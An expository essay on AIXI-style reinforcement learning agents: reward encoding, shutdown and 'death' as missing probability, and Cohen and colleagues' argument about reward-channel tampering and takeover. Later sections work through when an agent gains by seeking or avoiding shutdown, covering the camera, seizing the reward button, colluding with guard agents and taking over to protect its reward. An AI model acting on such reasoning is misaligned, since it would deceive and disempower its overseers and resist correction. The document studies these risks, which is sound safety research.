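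That head start can matter. Suppose that right after the first reward the agent must choose permanently between staying and leaving for a place that gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, worth 5 in total. It should stay after a reward of 1/2 and leave after a reward of 1. The one-bit agent values both options equally, so whichever it chooses, it loses 1.67 half the time. In the abstract of the thesis, Catt claims that the choice of reward space does not affect the agent's limiting performance. The theorems support only the weaker claim that the agent comes to predict the bits it receives. As in Hutter's HeavenHell example, predicting well does not guarantee good actions.

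### Several bits, one at a time

A builder can keep the reward exact by sending it as a string of bits over several cycles. But AIXI adds up the bits as separate rewards. As binary fractions, 100 is 0.5 and 011 is 0.375, so 100 is the better reward. An undiscounted agent gets a total of 1 from 100 and 2 from 011, so it prefers 011.

Halving the discount at every cycle would restore the order, but with three-bit rewards each whole reward would then count for an eighth of the one before, and the agent would hardly plan at all. Catt's repair halves the weight only within a reward. If each reward takes $d$ bits, and cycle $t = dn + m$ carries bit $m$ of reward $n$ (counting both from zero), the new discount is

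$$\gamma'(t) = \gamma(n)\cdot 2^{-m}, \qquad 0 \le m < d$$

For an agent that did not discount before, the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The string 100 is worth 1 and 011 is worth 0.75. These values are twice the intended ones, but they are in the right order. The weight jumps back up whenever a new reward begins, so the agent gives more weight to some later cycles than to earlier ones. Catt calls this unfortunate, though the sum of the weights stays finite if it was finite before.

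Values then match those of the original environment, provided that the agent's choices depend only on fully received rewards. Catt admits that this is a strong assumption and reports finding it hard to relax. The method also requires longer plans. With seven-bit rewards, a plan that used to cover five cycles has to cover 35, and the environment must not change while the bits arrive.

### The choices in a running program

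*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, receives all the bits of a reward in one cycle and reads them as a single number, which avoids the problem with 011.

The agent replaces AIXI's universal mixture with context tree weighting, a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. A context tree sorts past experience by its most recent bits and counts how often a 0 or a 1 followed. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a given context, the estimated probability of a 1 is

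$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth and gives simpler trees more weight, as AIXI does with programs. Each bit of the percept has its own tree, which also uses the earlier bits of the same percept as context. The agent predicts reward bits the same way it predicts observation bits. To plan, it samples possible futures from these predictions, adds up the rewards in each one as far as its horizon, and takes the action with the highest average total.

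Veness and colleagues add an offset to each reward so that none is negative, then write the result as an unsigned integer. The offset doesn't change the agent's decisions here, because all the plans it compares have the same number of cycles. In their Tiger test, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It gets −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the door to the gold and −1 for listening for the tiger. With an offset of 100, these rewards become 0, 110 and 99, or 0000000, 1101110 and 1100011 in seven bits.

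Errors in the higher bits change the reward more. Suppose the agent has listened nine times in some context and the top bit was 1 each time. The formula still gives a 0 a probability of 5%. That one wrong bit would turn a reward of −1 into −65, which the game never gives. The 5% chance of this lowers the expected reward by about 3 points, three times the actual penalty for listening. The same chance of error in the bottom bit would lower it by a twentieth of a point. The error shrinks with experience, but early on the agent plans with rewards that exist only because of the encoding.

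The table gives eight of the nine tests. The results date from 2010 or before, and the games were small even then. The averages come from 5,000 cycles without exploration, after the agent had learned for 2,500 to 500,000 cycles, depending on the game.

| Test | Observation bits | Reward bits | Reward rule | Horizon in cycles | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 1 | 1 | 1 for reaching the third of four cells, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
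| Cheese Maze | 4 | 5 | 10 for cheese, −1 for a move, −10 for hitting a wall | 8 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 2 | 7 | 10 for gold, −1 for listening, −100 for the tiger | 5 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 3 | 8 | as in Tiger, but 30 for gold | 4 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 1 | 1 | 1 for reaching one corner, otherwise 0 | 12 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe | 18 | 3 | 2 for a win, 1 for a draw, −2 for a loss, −3 for an illegal move | 9 | 0.60 |
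| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 2 | 2 | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 4 | 0.25 |
| Partially Observable Pacman | 16 | 8 | 10 per pellet, 100 for eating them all, −1 for a move, −10 for hitting a wall, −50 for being caught | 4 | charts only; improved with experience and search |

Veness and colleagues report near-optimal play on every test except Pacman, for which the best policy was unknown. The rules of each test set the range of possible rewards, which determines how many bits the reward needs. Tiger's rewards span 111 integers, which fit into seven bits. Extended Tiger raises the reward for finding the gold from 10 to 30, which widens the range to 131 integers. Seven bits can encode only 128 values, so Extended Tiger needs eight.

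Extra reward bits also shorten the agent's memory, because a context tree looks back a fixed number of bits. In the 4 × 4 Grid it looks back 96 bits, and a cycle takes four (two for the action and one each for observation and reward), so the agent remembers 24 cycles. If the designers had written the same 0 or 1 in eight bits, it would have remembered fewer than nine cycles. In Pacman a cycle takes 26 bits, so 96 bits cover fewer than four cycles. An agent with such a short memory is unlikely to connect a delayed reward with the action that earned it.

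In the 1d-maze and the 4 × 4 Grid, the observation is always the same, so the agent can find its way only by remembering which moves brought no reward. This requires the kind of policy that Catt's positive theorem excludes, but it causes no problem here because the rewards in both games are already single bits.

The horizon determines which parts of the reward rule affect the agent's plans. In Pacman, the agent takes the 100 points for clearing the maze into account only when the last pellet is at most four moves away. Until then, it in effect plays to eat pellets and avoid ghosts and walls. Planning can also be too crude to reach a reward several actions away, as in Extended Tiger, where the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that follows each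 first action with random ones, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" reports that, when observed in play, the Pacman agent avoided walls, looked for food and ran from ghosts, but had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. The published reward rule gives no points for catching a ghost, so the agent had at most an indirect reason to chase one. The paper describes this as a gap in the agent's learning, but it may be a mismatch between the intended task and the reward signal.

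These games pause until the agent moves, so the designers never had to choose a cycle length in seconds. To play near-optimally, the agent needed between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds of search per cycle, with Extended Tiger taking the longest. A robot's surroundings may change during a 12.6-second search, so its builder would have to trade planning quality against speed.

### Later approximations

Later agents also receive the reward from the environment as part of the percept, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but they use it differently. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) describes an agent that summarises its history with logical features, which are yes-or-no questions about what has happened so far. The agent keeps the features that help it predict rewards. Its selection rule adjusts for how often each reward occurs, because otherwise it would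 tend to discard features that predict only rare rewards, and those may matter most. Context trees then predict the resulting states and the rewards, again bit by bit.

Selecting features this way greatly reduces the amount of modelling needed, but it also makes the agent's model of the world depend on the reward channel. For example, a feature that records what is under the bed would be of little use to a robot rewarded for rooms that look tidy from the doorway.

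Unlike the teacher, the human operator in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) gives the agent new environment models while it runs, and the rewards still come from the environment. After each cycle, the agent multiplies each model's weight by $p^{\eta}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the reward received and $\eta$ is a learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, a model that consistently assigns the actual reward a probability of 0.9 gains on one that assigns it 0.3 by a factor of 3 per cycle, or 243 after five cycles.

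Observations affect these weights only through the states from which the models predict rewards. A model that predicts the wrong camera image can therefore keep its full weight, whereas AIXI would drop it. A fault in the reward channel would also do more damage, because weight would shift to whichever model best predicted the faulty rewards. Both groups tested their agents on controlling epidemics in large contact networks.

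*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that does not model its environment. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ cycles. It picks the action with the highest predicted return, except when it occasionally explores at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the agent's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. The proof requires the agent's class of predictors to include the true probabilities of the returns that its own behaviour produces.

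AIQI has a built-in delay even if every reward arrives immediately. The agent cannot compute an action's return until it has received all $H$ rewards that make up the return, so the latest returns are always missing from its record. Kim and Lee solve this by writing a return into the history only once every $N$ cycles, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and rotating among $N$ predictors. With a discount of 0.9, $H$ must be at least 29 to cover at least 95% of the total weight, so the agent needs at least 29 predictors.

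AIQI scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds them down to one of $M$ levels, which keeps the rounding error below $1/M$. With a discount of 0.9, the scaling multiplies an immediate reward by 0.1, so a reward of 0.4 with no reward after it gives a return of 0.04. If $M$ is 20, the levels are 0.05 apart, and AIQI records that return as 0.

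## What a silent channel means to the agent: zero reward, shutdown and death

If the cable between the teacher's button and the robot breaks, the robot's input circuit still reads a value in every cycle. In the seven-bit code that Veness and colleagues used for Tiger, a line with no voltage would read as 0000000, which stands for −100, the penalty for opening the tiger's door. In a code without an offset, it would read as a reward of 0. A builder could instead make the circuit repeat the last reward it received, but that would give the robot a reason to cut the cable just after receiving a high reward.

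In all these cases a percept still arrives, so AIXI can treat the broken cable like any other change in its environment. Switching the machine off overnight is even less of a problem, because AIXI measures time in cycles rather than seconds. If its memory is preserved, the first percept in the morning directly follows the last one from the evening.

If nobody switches the machine back on after a shutdown, or if something destroys it, the agent receives no more percepts. It therefore needs a value for a future in which its percepts stop.

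### Where the missing probability comes from

An environment hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability to each percept $e$ that might come next. If these add up to less than one, the shortfall is the semimeasure loss. After history $h$ and action $a$ it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid ha)$$

A hypothesis that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a green light, 0.3 to a red light and 0 to anything else has a loss of 0.2, which comes from programs that halt or get stuck in a loop.

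Wyeth and Hutter explain why nobody can throw these programs out at the start. To approximate the mixture, a machine has to list the programs in it, and no algorithm can determine which ones will keep predicting forever. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps of computation may print its next percept one step later.

An approximation that runs AIXI's programs for a limited time has a larger gap than AIXI, because some programs have not yet had time to print their next percept. MC-AIXI-CTW has no gap, because the probabilities its context trees assign to the next bit being 0 or 1 always add up to one. The agent therefore cannot represent an end to its percepts unless its builder adds a special percept for it.

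### Rewards earned before the end

AIXI's original formula sums over programs that print every percept up to the last cycle $m$. A future that stops at cycle $m-1$ therefore adds nothing to the sum, not even the rewards the agent would have collected before the stop.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give an example with an infinite horizon. The agent chooses once between action $\alpha$, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, and action $\beta$, which gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ and lets the environment continue forever with no further reward. An agent that wants reward should choose $\alpha$. But the infinite-horizon value function in Hutter's 2005 book assigns $\alpha$ a value of 0, because it in effect counts only the futures in which the agent survives forever, so the agent chooses $\beta$.

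The alternative is to credit each reward when it arrives. If $a$ is the action the policy takes after $h$, this recursive value is

$$W_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\bigl(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1}W_\nu(hae)\bigr)\,\nu(e \mid ha)$$

Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive definition mainly for another reason: it lets an ordinary computer, given ever more time, approach a nearly optimal policy with an infinite horizon. They took no position on whether environments really end. The two definitions agree whenever the probabilities add up to one, so the choice matters only because of the semimeasure loss. The results below use the recursive definition.

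### Death as a reward of zero for ever

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and therefore takes no more actions, since it needs a new percept to choose its next action.

Martin and colleagues compare this with a more familiar way to model death, as a state that the agent can enter but never leave. To any environment $\mu$, they add a new percept with a reward of 0, which has the probability that $\mu$ leaves unassigned and repeats forever once it has arrived. The probabilities of the new environment add up to one, and they prove that every policy has the same value in it as in $\mu$, since the repeated zeros add nothing to the sum. The agent therefore acts as if death gave a reward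 of 0 in every cycle, although nobody specified that reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses this reading for one of its value functions.

Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning agents often do specify the reward that follows the end of a task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that when a program learns rewards from human preferences, the data can leave undetermined a constant added to every reward. When tasks vary in length, that constant can determine whether the agent earns more by ending a task or continuing it. One remedy is to add endless steps after the end, each with a reward of 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this assumes something about what people want. If finishing one task frees the agent to earn rewards on another, the time afterwards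 may be worth more than 0.

Because death has a fixed value of 0, the sign of the other rewards determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its true environment, assuming it always has at least one action with a value other than 0. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If they are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

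Many reward schemes use both positive and negative rewards. A chess agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss gains nothing from a breakdown while it is winning. In a lost position, an end to its percepts would be worth 0, which is more than the −1 it expects.

Hutter's robot shows how easily a builder could make shutdown the better-scoring option. With equal weights on battery and teacher and twenty cycles to plan for, charging before carrying the box scored 13.8, and carrying it first scored 6.2. Now suppose the builder subtracts 1 from every reward, so that a perfect cycle scores 0 and any other cycle scores less. Charging first lasts all twenty cycles and totals −6.2. Carrying first lasts only ten, until the battery is flat and the reward stays at 0, and totals −3.8, so the robot carries the box first and lets its battery run out.

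### The perilous environment

The two theorems cover actions that are certain to be fatal. For actions that are only risky, Wyeth and Hutter give an example they call the perilous environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2. The discount on the reward in cycle $t$ is $2^{-t}$.

An agent that always chooses action 1 receives every reward, and its value is $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its reward in cycle $t$ only if it has survived $t$ coin flips, so its value is

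$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 \;=\; 2\cdot\frac{1}{3} \;=\; \frac{2}{3}$$

The agent prefers action 1. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the values to $1+c$ and $(2+c)/3$, which are equal at $c=-1/2$. When $c$ is below $-1/2$, the agent prefers the action that risks death.

| Constant added | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 | Choice |
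|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

With a constant of −0.75, both rewards are still positive, but the agent accepts a 50% chance of death in every cycle. Keeping all rewards above zero therefore stops an agent from choosing certain death, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking bad gambles.

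If action 2 were safe, the values would be $1+c$ and $2+c$, and no constant could change their order. The constant matters in the perilous environment because the agent collects it only while it is running. In general, adding $c$ to every reward raises a policy's value by

$$c\sum_{t}\gamma_t\,\Pr(\text{percept } t \text{ arrives})$$

which is $c$ for action 1 and $c/3$ for action 2. A positive constant is a wage for staying on, and a negative one is a charge. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, by contrast, changes nothing, since the reward for being dead is 0 before and after.

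Adding 100 to every reward in Tiger doesn't change which plan is best, provided the plans are of equal length. If the agent could switch itself off and get zero reward from then on, the offset would give it an extra 100 for every cycle it stayed on, whatever it did. An agent that could only listen would do better to stop under the original rewards, since it would get −1 per cycle, but with the offset it would get 99 per cycle and listen forever.

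The timing of the reward matters here too. In the perilous environment, the agent never receives the fatal cycle's reward because the percept that would carry it never arrives. If the reward of 2 arrived just before the end, always choosing action 2 would be worth 4/3, and the agent would prefer it with no constant added. If a robot can destroy itself during an errand, its builder has to know whether the reward for the errand arrives before or after the robot is destroyed.

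### What survival teaches

So far the agent has known its odds of dying, but AIXI has to learn them, and it can never observe its own death, which would be the clearest evidence of the danger.

Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its safe twin, in which the missing probability is distributed proportionally among the percepts so that their probabilities sum to one. Each time the agent survives a risky cycle, the twin gains weight relative to the true environment. If the risk is 10% per cycle and the agent starts with equal weight on both hypotheses, its first estimate of the risk is 5%. After twenty cycles, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of the twin, and the estimate has fallen to about 1%, although the true risk is still 10%.

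Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only the histories in which it is still alive. Martin and colleagues also prove that, along the history AIXI actually lives through, its estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero in the long run, even if the environment is risky. This limit means little in an environment with a constant 10% risk of death, because no agent lives to reach it, but the estimate starts falling from the first cycle.

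That drift can make an agent reckless. Suppose AIXI is in the perilous environment with no constant added, and it gives equal weight to the true environment and to a safe twin in which action 2 always gives reward 2. Always choosing action 2 then has an expected value of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 2=\tfrac43$, so the agent chooses it. If it survives, the odds for the twin double and the expected value rises to 1.56. An agent that knew the true environment would have chosen action 1 from the start.

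AIXI does not always come to believe that it is indestructible. In another of their examples, one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gains no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal, so it can keep believing that hypothesis forever. In their words, AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal".

An agent could find out what a silent channel means by trying everything, but Catt reports that any asymptotically optimal agent eventually becomes incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour becomes optimal in the long run in every environment of a broad class. In his experiments such agents often fell into traps, and an agent that let a human mentor guide its exploration did better.

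Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sign of the rewards could serve as a safety device. Designers who fear an agent that keeps improving itself could give it only negative rewards. The agent would then destroy itself once it became competent enough, without anyone having to specify the exact trigger. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

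Their results about learning add a further difficulty. The theorem about negative rewards assumes that the agent knows which actions are fatal. AIXI has to guess, and each failed attempt to die lowers its estimate that similar attempts will work. After enough failures, it may settle for making its percepts less unpleasant and keep operating, which the device was meant to prevent.

### Missing probability as ignorance

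Everything since the equivalence theorem has relied on interpreting the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide, and they suggest a different interpretation. A program that stops printing has no further predictions, but the world may well continue, so the missing probability measures what the agent does not know.

Wyeth makes the case informally in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. The programs in the mixture tend to stop after histories that are simple to describe. A history ending in the agent's destruction may be one of these, but in many others nothing is destroyed. AIXI could also expect its percepts to continue after its body is destroyed. It might predict a black camera image and actions that no longer have any effect. (How it could represent its own hardware is a separate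 problem.) I find the first half of this argument stronger because it explains why the death reading would be wrong even in a world without danger.

An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance still needs a rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter examine one from the theory of imprecise probability. The agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations and values each policy by its worst case. This value is a Choquet integral. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst case is zero reward forever, and the rule gives the same values as the death reading.

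Treating a break as zero reward and treating it as the worst continuation give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation after a break gives a reward of 1 at every step. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 by 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent now prefers it to the alternative, which has value 1. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward also raises the worst continuation, so the values become $1+c$ and $4/3+c$ and the agent still prefers action 2.

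Another option is to normalise, as in the safe twin, and give the missing probability to the percepts that the hypotheses predict. The table compares the options.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Can adding a constant change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | yes |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | no |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | no, if the 0 shifts too |
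| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | no |

The second and third rows differ only in a reward that the environment never gives. Under the worst-case rule, listing 0 as a possible reward switches the agent from action 2 to action 1. The result about negative rewards also no longer holds under this rule. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, a missing percept counts as −1 forever, so the agent has nothing to gain from it.

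Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst case, and he thinks the ignorance reading lends some support to normalising. In favour of normalising, he also cites a result that the normalised mixture can learn to predict selected bits of a partly adversarial sequence, where the original mixture fails. A commenter on his essay defended some pessimism, arguing that AIXI cannot optimise what it cannot predict, so the unpredicted part of the future will probably turn out worse than the part it controls. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the joint paper as an early conference version without complete proofs.

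A designer who accepts the death reading mainly has to compare 0 with the reward the agent can expect while it runs. That expected reward must not be much above 0 if the agent should accept being switched off, and must not be below 0 if it should look after itself. The designer can add an "off" percept and choose its reward, which then shifts with the others, but programs that stop by themselves will still count as 0.

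Someone who prefers the worst-case rule must instead decide what the lowest possible reward is, counting any spare code that the channel could carry but never does. If Wyeth is right that AIXI may expect black images after its body is gone, the agent will also predict what its reward line reads then, so the builder again has to consider what a dead cable reads. Disconnecting the line for short periods during training would give the agent some evidence about this, but the builder would have to decide beforehand whether a disconnected line should read 0 or −100.

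## What the agent concludes from a reward that arrives through a sensor

A builder who sometimes disconnects the reward line during training shows the agent that its reward depends on the line. If the line never fails, the agent sees only that its reward is high whenever the room is tidy, and it can't tell whether the reward depends on the tidy room itself or only on the signal that follows it.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same rewards

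Michael Cohen, a computer scientist who has written several papers with Hutter, explains the problem with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so nobody has to worry about inattentive teachers or bugs in a scoring program. But the agent runs on a computer, so to give it the number as a reward, someone has to point a camera at the box, run software that reads the digits, and send the result to the agent.

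The agent can now explain its rewards in two ways. Under the distant hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box. Under the near hypothesis, its reward is the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls them the distal and the proximal model, after a puzzle in philosophy about why a thought can be about a tree and not about the light that reaches the eye.)

As long as nothing gets between the box and the camera, the two numbers are equal and both hypotheses predict every reward correctly. AIXI therefore keeps both, and their relative weights stay at their starting values however many such rewards it receives.

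If someone holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.5, the distant hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.5 and the near one predicts 1. With this wiring the agent would receive 1, which would refute the distant hypothesis.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They find that the agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. No observation or experiment can refute this, since every reward the agent has seen is one that somebody sent.

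A real reward channel has more than two links. When a teacher rewards Hutter's robot for a tidy room, the robot could conclude that the reward originates at any of them.

| The reward depends on | Best way to get it | What would refute this |
|---|---|---|
| the state of the room | tidy up | a reward for clothes pushed under the bed |
| what the teacher sees from the doorway | hide the mess | a reward for a visible mess after flattery or a threat |
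| the teacher's decision to press | flatter or threaten her | a reward when the robot presses the button itself |
| the button | seize the button | a reward from a voltage applied to the wire |
| the signal on the wire | supply the voltage | a reward from a number written straight into memory |
| the number in memory | write the number | nothing the robot could observe |

All six hypotheses are consistent with the experience of a robot that has always tidied up properly for an attentive teacher. Each refutation moves the robot at least one row down the table, further from the intended task.

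With the magic box, the ambiguity remains even when the designers reward exactly the right thing. The boat that drove in circles was different because its programmers had chosen a poor scoring rule. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) remark in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that someone could read a list of cases like the boat's and conclude that the designers weren't careful enough.

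### When a test is worth its cost

An agent that finds both hypotheses plausible can test them with a card, but the test takes time away from its work. Suppose the designers post the robot's score on an ordinary screen, and the program for the distant hypothesis is three bits shorter than the program for the near one. The distant hypothesis then has eight times the weight, so if these are the only two hypotheses, the distant one has probability 8/9 and the near one 1/9.

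The robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step for normal work. If it spends a step covering the camera with a card that reads 1, it receives 1 under the near hypothesis but 0 under the distant hypothesis, because it has neglected its work and its score drops.

With $n$ steps left, working throughout brings $0.5n$. If the robot tests first, then with probability 8/9 it loses one step's reward and goes back to work, and with probability 1/9 it leaves the card up and gets 1 in every step. The expected gain from testing is

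$$\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2}+\frac{1}{9}\cdot n-\frac{n}{2}=\frac{n-8}{18}$$

The robot is indifferent to testing when eight steps remain. When more remain, it tests by covering the camera, even though it thinks doing so will probably earn it nothing. With 1,000 steps left, testing raises its expected total reward from 500 to about 555.

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

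| Change to the example | When the test pays |
|---|---|
| none | more than 8 steps remain |
| a failed test also costs the next ten steps' reward | more than 88 steps remain |
| normal work brings 0.9 instead of 0.5 | more than 72 steps remain |
| the near hypothesis is 20 bits longer instead of 3 | more than 1,048,576 steps remain |
| no last step, discount of 0.9 | always |
| no last step, discount of 0.8 | never |
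| 5% chance that someone switches the robot off after the test | more than 15 steps remain |
| 10% chance that someone switches the robot off after the test | never |

The designers can punish the robot by posting zeros on the screen for ten steps, which raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. The zeros lower the robot's reward only if the distant hypothesis is true. If the near hypothesis is true, the robot leaves the card up and never receives them.

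Switching the robot off works as a deterrent under both hypotheses, provided that the robot values shutdown at 0. Testing raises its expected reward in later steps from 0.5 to about 0.56, and a 10% chance of shutdown brings that back down to 0.5. So a modest risk of shutdown deters the robot from testing, however long its horizon. If the robot could prevent its own shutdown, the first row would apply again.

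Discounting works like a short horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 gives all the steps together ten times the weight of the first step, while a factor of 0.8 gives them five times.

The prior has the strongest effect, because each extra bit doubles the threshold. With one-second steps, a 20-bit difference deters a robot from testing if it has less than 12 days left, and a 30-bit difference deters it if it has less than 34 years left. These figures assume that the robot loses a whole step's reward when it runs a test.

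### Cohen's six assumptions

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument rests on six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what brings reward in each one within the first few tries.

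This assumption need not hold for an agent trained on a single narrow task, which may perform well without ever considering what its reward depends on. But such an agent can't take on new tasks as they come up. AIXI satisfies the assumption by definition, because its mixture contains every computable hypothesis.

The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Such an agent runs a test when two hypotheses are comparably plausible and testing them requires giving up little reward, but not when the odds against a hypothesis are a billion to one and only five more rewards are at stake. AIXI makes this calculation automatically because it averages over its hypotheses when it plans.

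Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and he thinks it could be safe for that reason. He doubts that anyone would depart from ordinary reinforcement learning in this way by accident.

Cohen's third assumption is that the distant hypothesis doesn't start out vastly more plausible than the near one. This assumption fails for chess. A chess program can predict its rewards from the rules of the game, while the near hypothesis also requires a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and a scoring routine that someone could interfere with. The extra bits needed to describe these make the near hypothesis so improbable that a rational agent wouldn't use even one move to test it.

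A household robot already has to understand cameras, computers and people to do its job, so it needs few extra bits to represent a reward that depends on the camera. Denying the third assumption therefore usually means keeping the agent ignorant of the world outside its task, which rules out most of the work people want a general agent for.

One of the interviewers suggested getting round this by holding up a sheet of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal for this, for example from a button. The near hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless the button is down". It still fits the data but is slightly longer, and designers might lengthen it further by adding more such exceptions. By the arithmetic above, ten extra bits would raise the threshold from 8 steps to 8,192. Cohen would like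 people to investigate this approach. It would work only if the exceptions lengthened the near hypothesis much more than the distant one.

His fourth assumption is that the agent can run tests without giving up much reward. A clever agent can usually find such a test. If a test lost the robot 0.05 reward instead of 0.5, it would be worth running even with only one step left afterward. But a chess program that can only choose among about 20 moves has hardly any way to experiment.

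The fourth assumption also fails for an agent with a short horizon, because a test takes a large share of the time the agent cares about. For example, the agent in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's design plans only to the end of the current episode, which it spends in a sealed room with its operator. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to do work that brings reward only after its horizon.

An agent that satisfies the first four assumptions will run the test and find that the near hypothesis is right. The remaining two assumptions concern what it can do with that knowledge. The fifth is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced one would probably find out how.

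Cohen thinks the agent would have to go that far because people may take down a card in front of a camera, or a comet may hit the building. If the agent could raise the probability of a million years of maximal reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it would do so, because its objective doesn't penalize energy use.

The interviewer objected that it would be far easier for the agent to change a few lines of its own code, or to set the memory cell that holds the reward to its maximum. Cohen agreed that this might be easier, but said the designers would notice and shut the agent down the next day, so it would also have to secure the computer.

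The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. Cohen has in mind a contest over energy, which people need to grow food and the agent would use to protect its reward channel. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news item about the 2022 paper, reports the conclusion that such an agent would leave people no energy for food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that humanity probably could not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

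Designers could try to make the last two assumptions false by using other advanced agents as guards. Cohen expects this to fail if the guards also maximise reward. The agent they are guarding could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He also considers two agents, each of which gains when the other loses, and thinks the balance between them would last only until one made a mistake.

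The simpler way to deny the fifth assumption is to limit what the agent can do, which also limits its usefulness. Cohen doubts that an agent unable to take over would cause a smaller version of the same disaster, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad, making misbehavior a poor way to collect long-term reward. This argument matches the last row of the second table, but it assumes the agent foresees the shutdown. Researchers have measured reward tampering in agents far too weak to take over.

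### The argument applied to AIXI

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues gave a shorter argument about AIXI itself. The hypothesis "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer" is computable, so AIXI's mixture contains it. Because the hypothesis is true, they expect it to come to dominate the others. If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and control the key, AIXI would find and follow it. They describe this as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

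Learning alone does not make the near hypothesis dominant, even if it is true. If nothing ever interferes with the channel, the distant hypothesis predicts AIXI's history just as well and keeps its weight. The near hypothesis becomes dominant only after a test, or after an accident such as a curtain blowing across the lens. The first four assumptions of the later argument give a reason to expect such a test.

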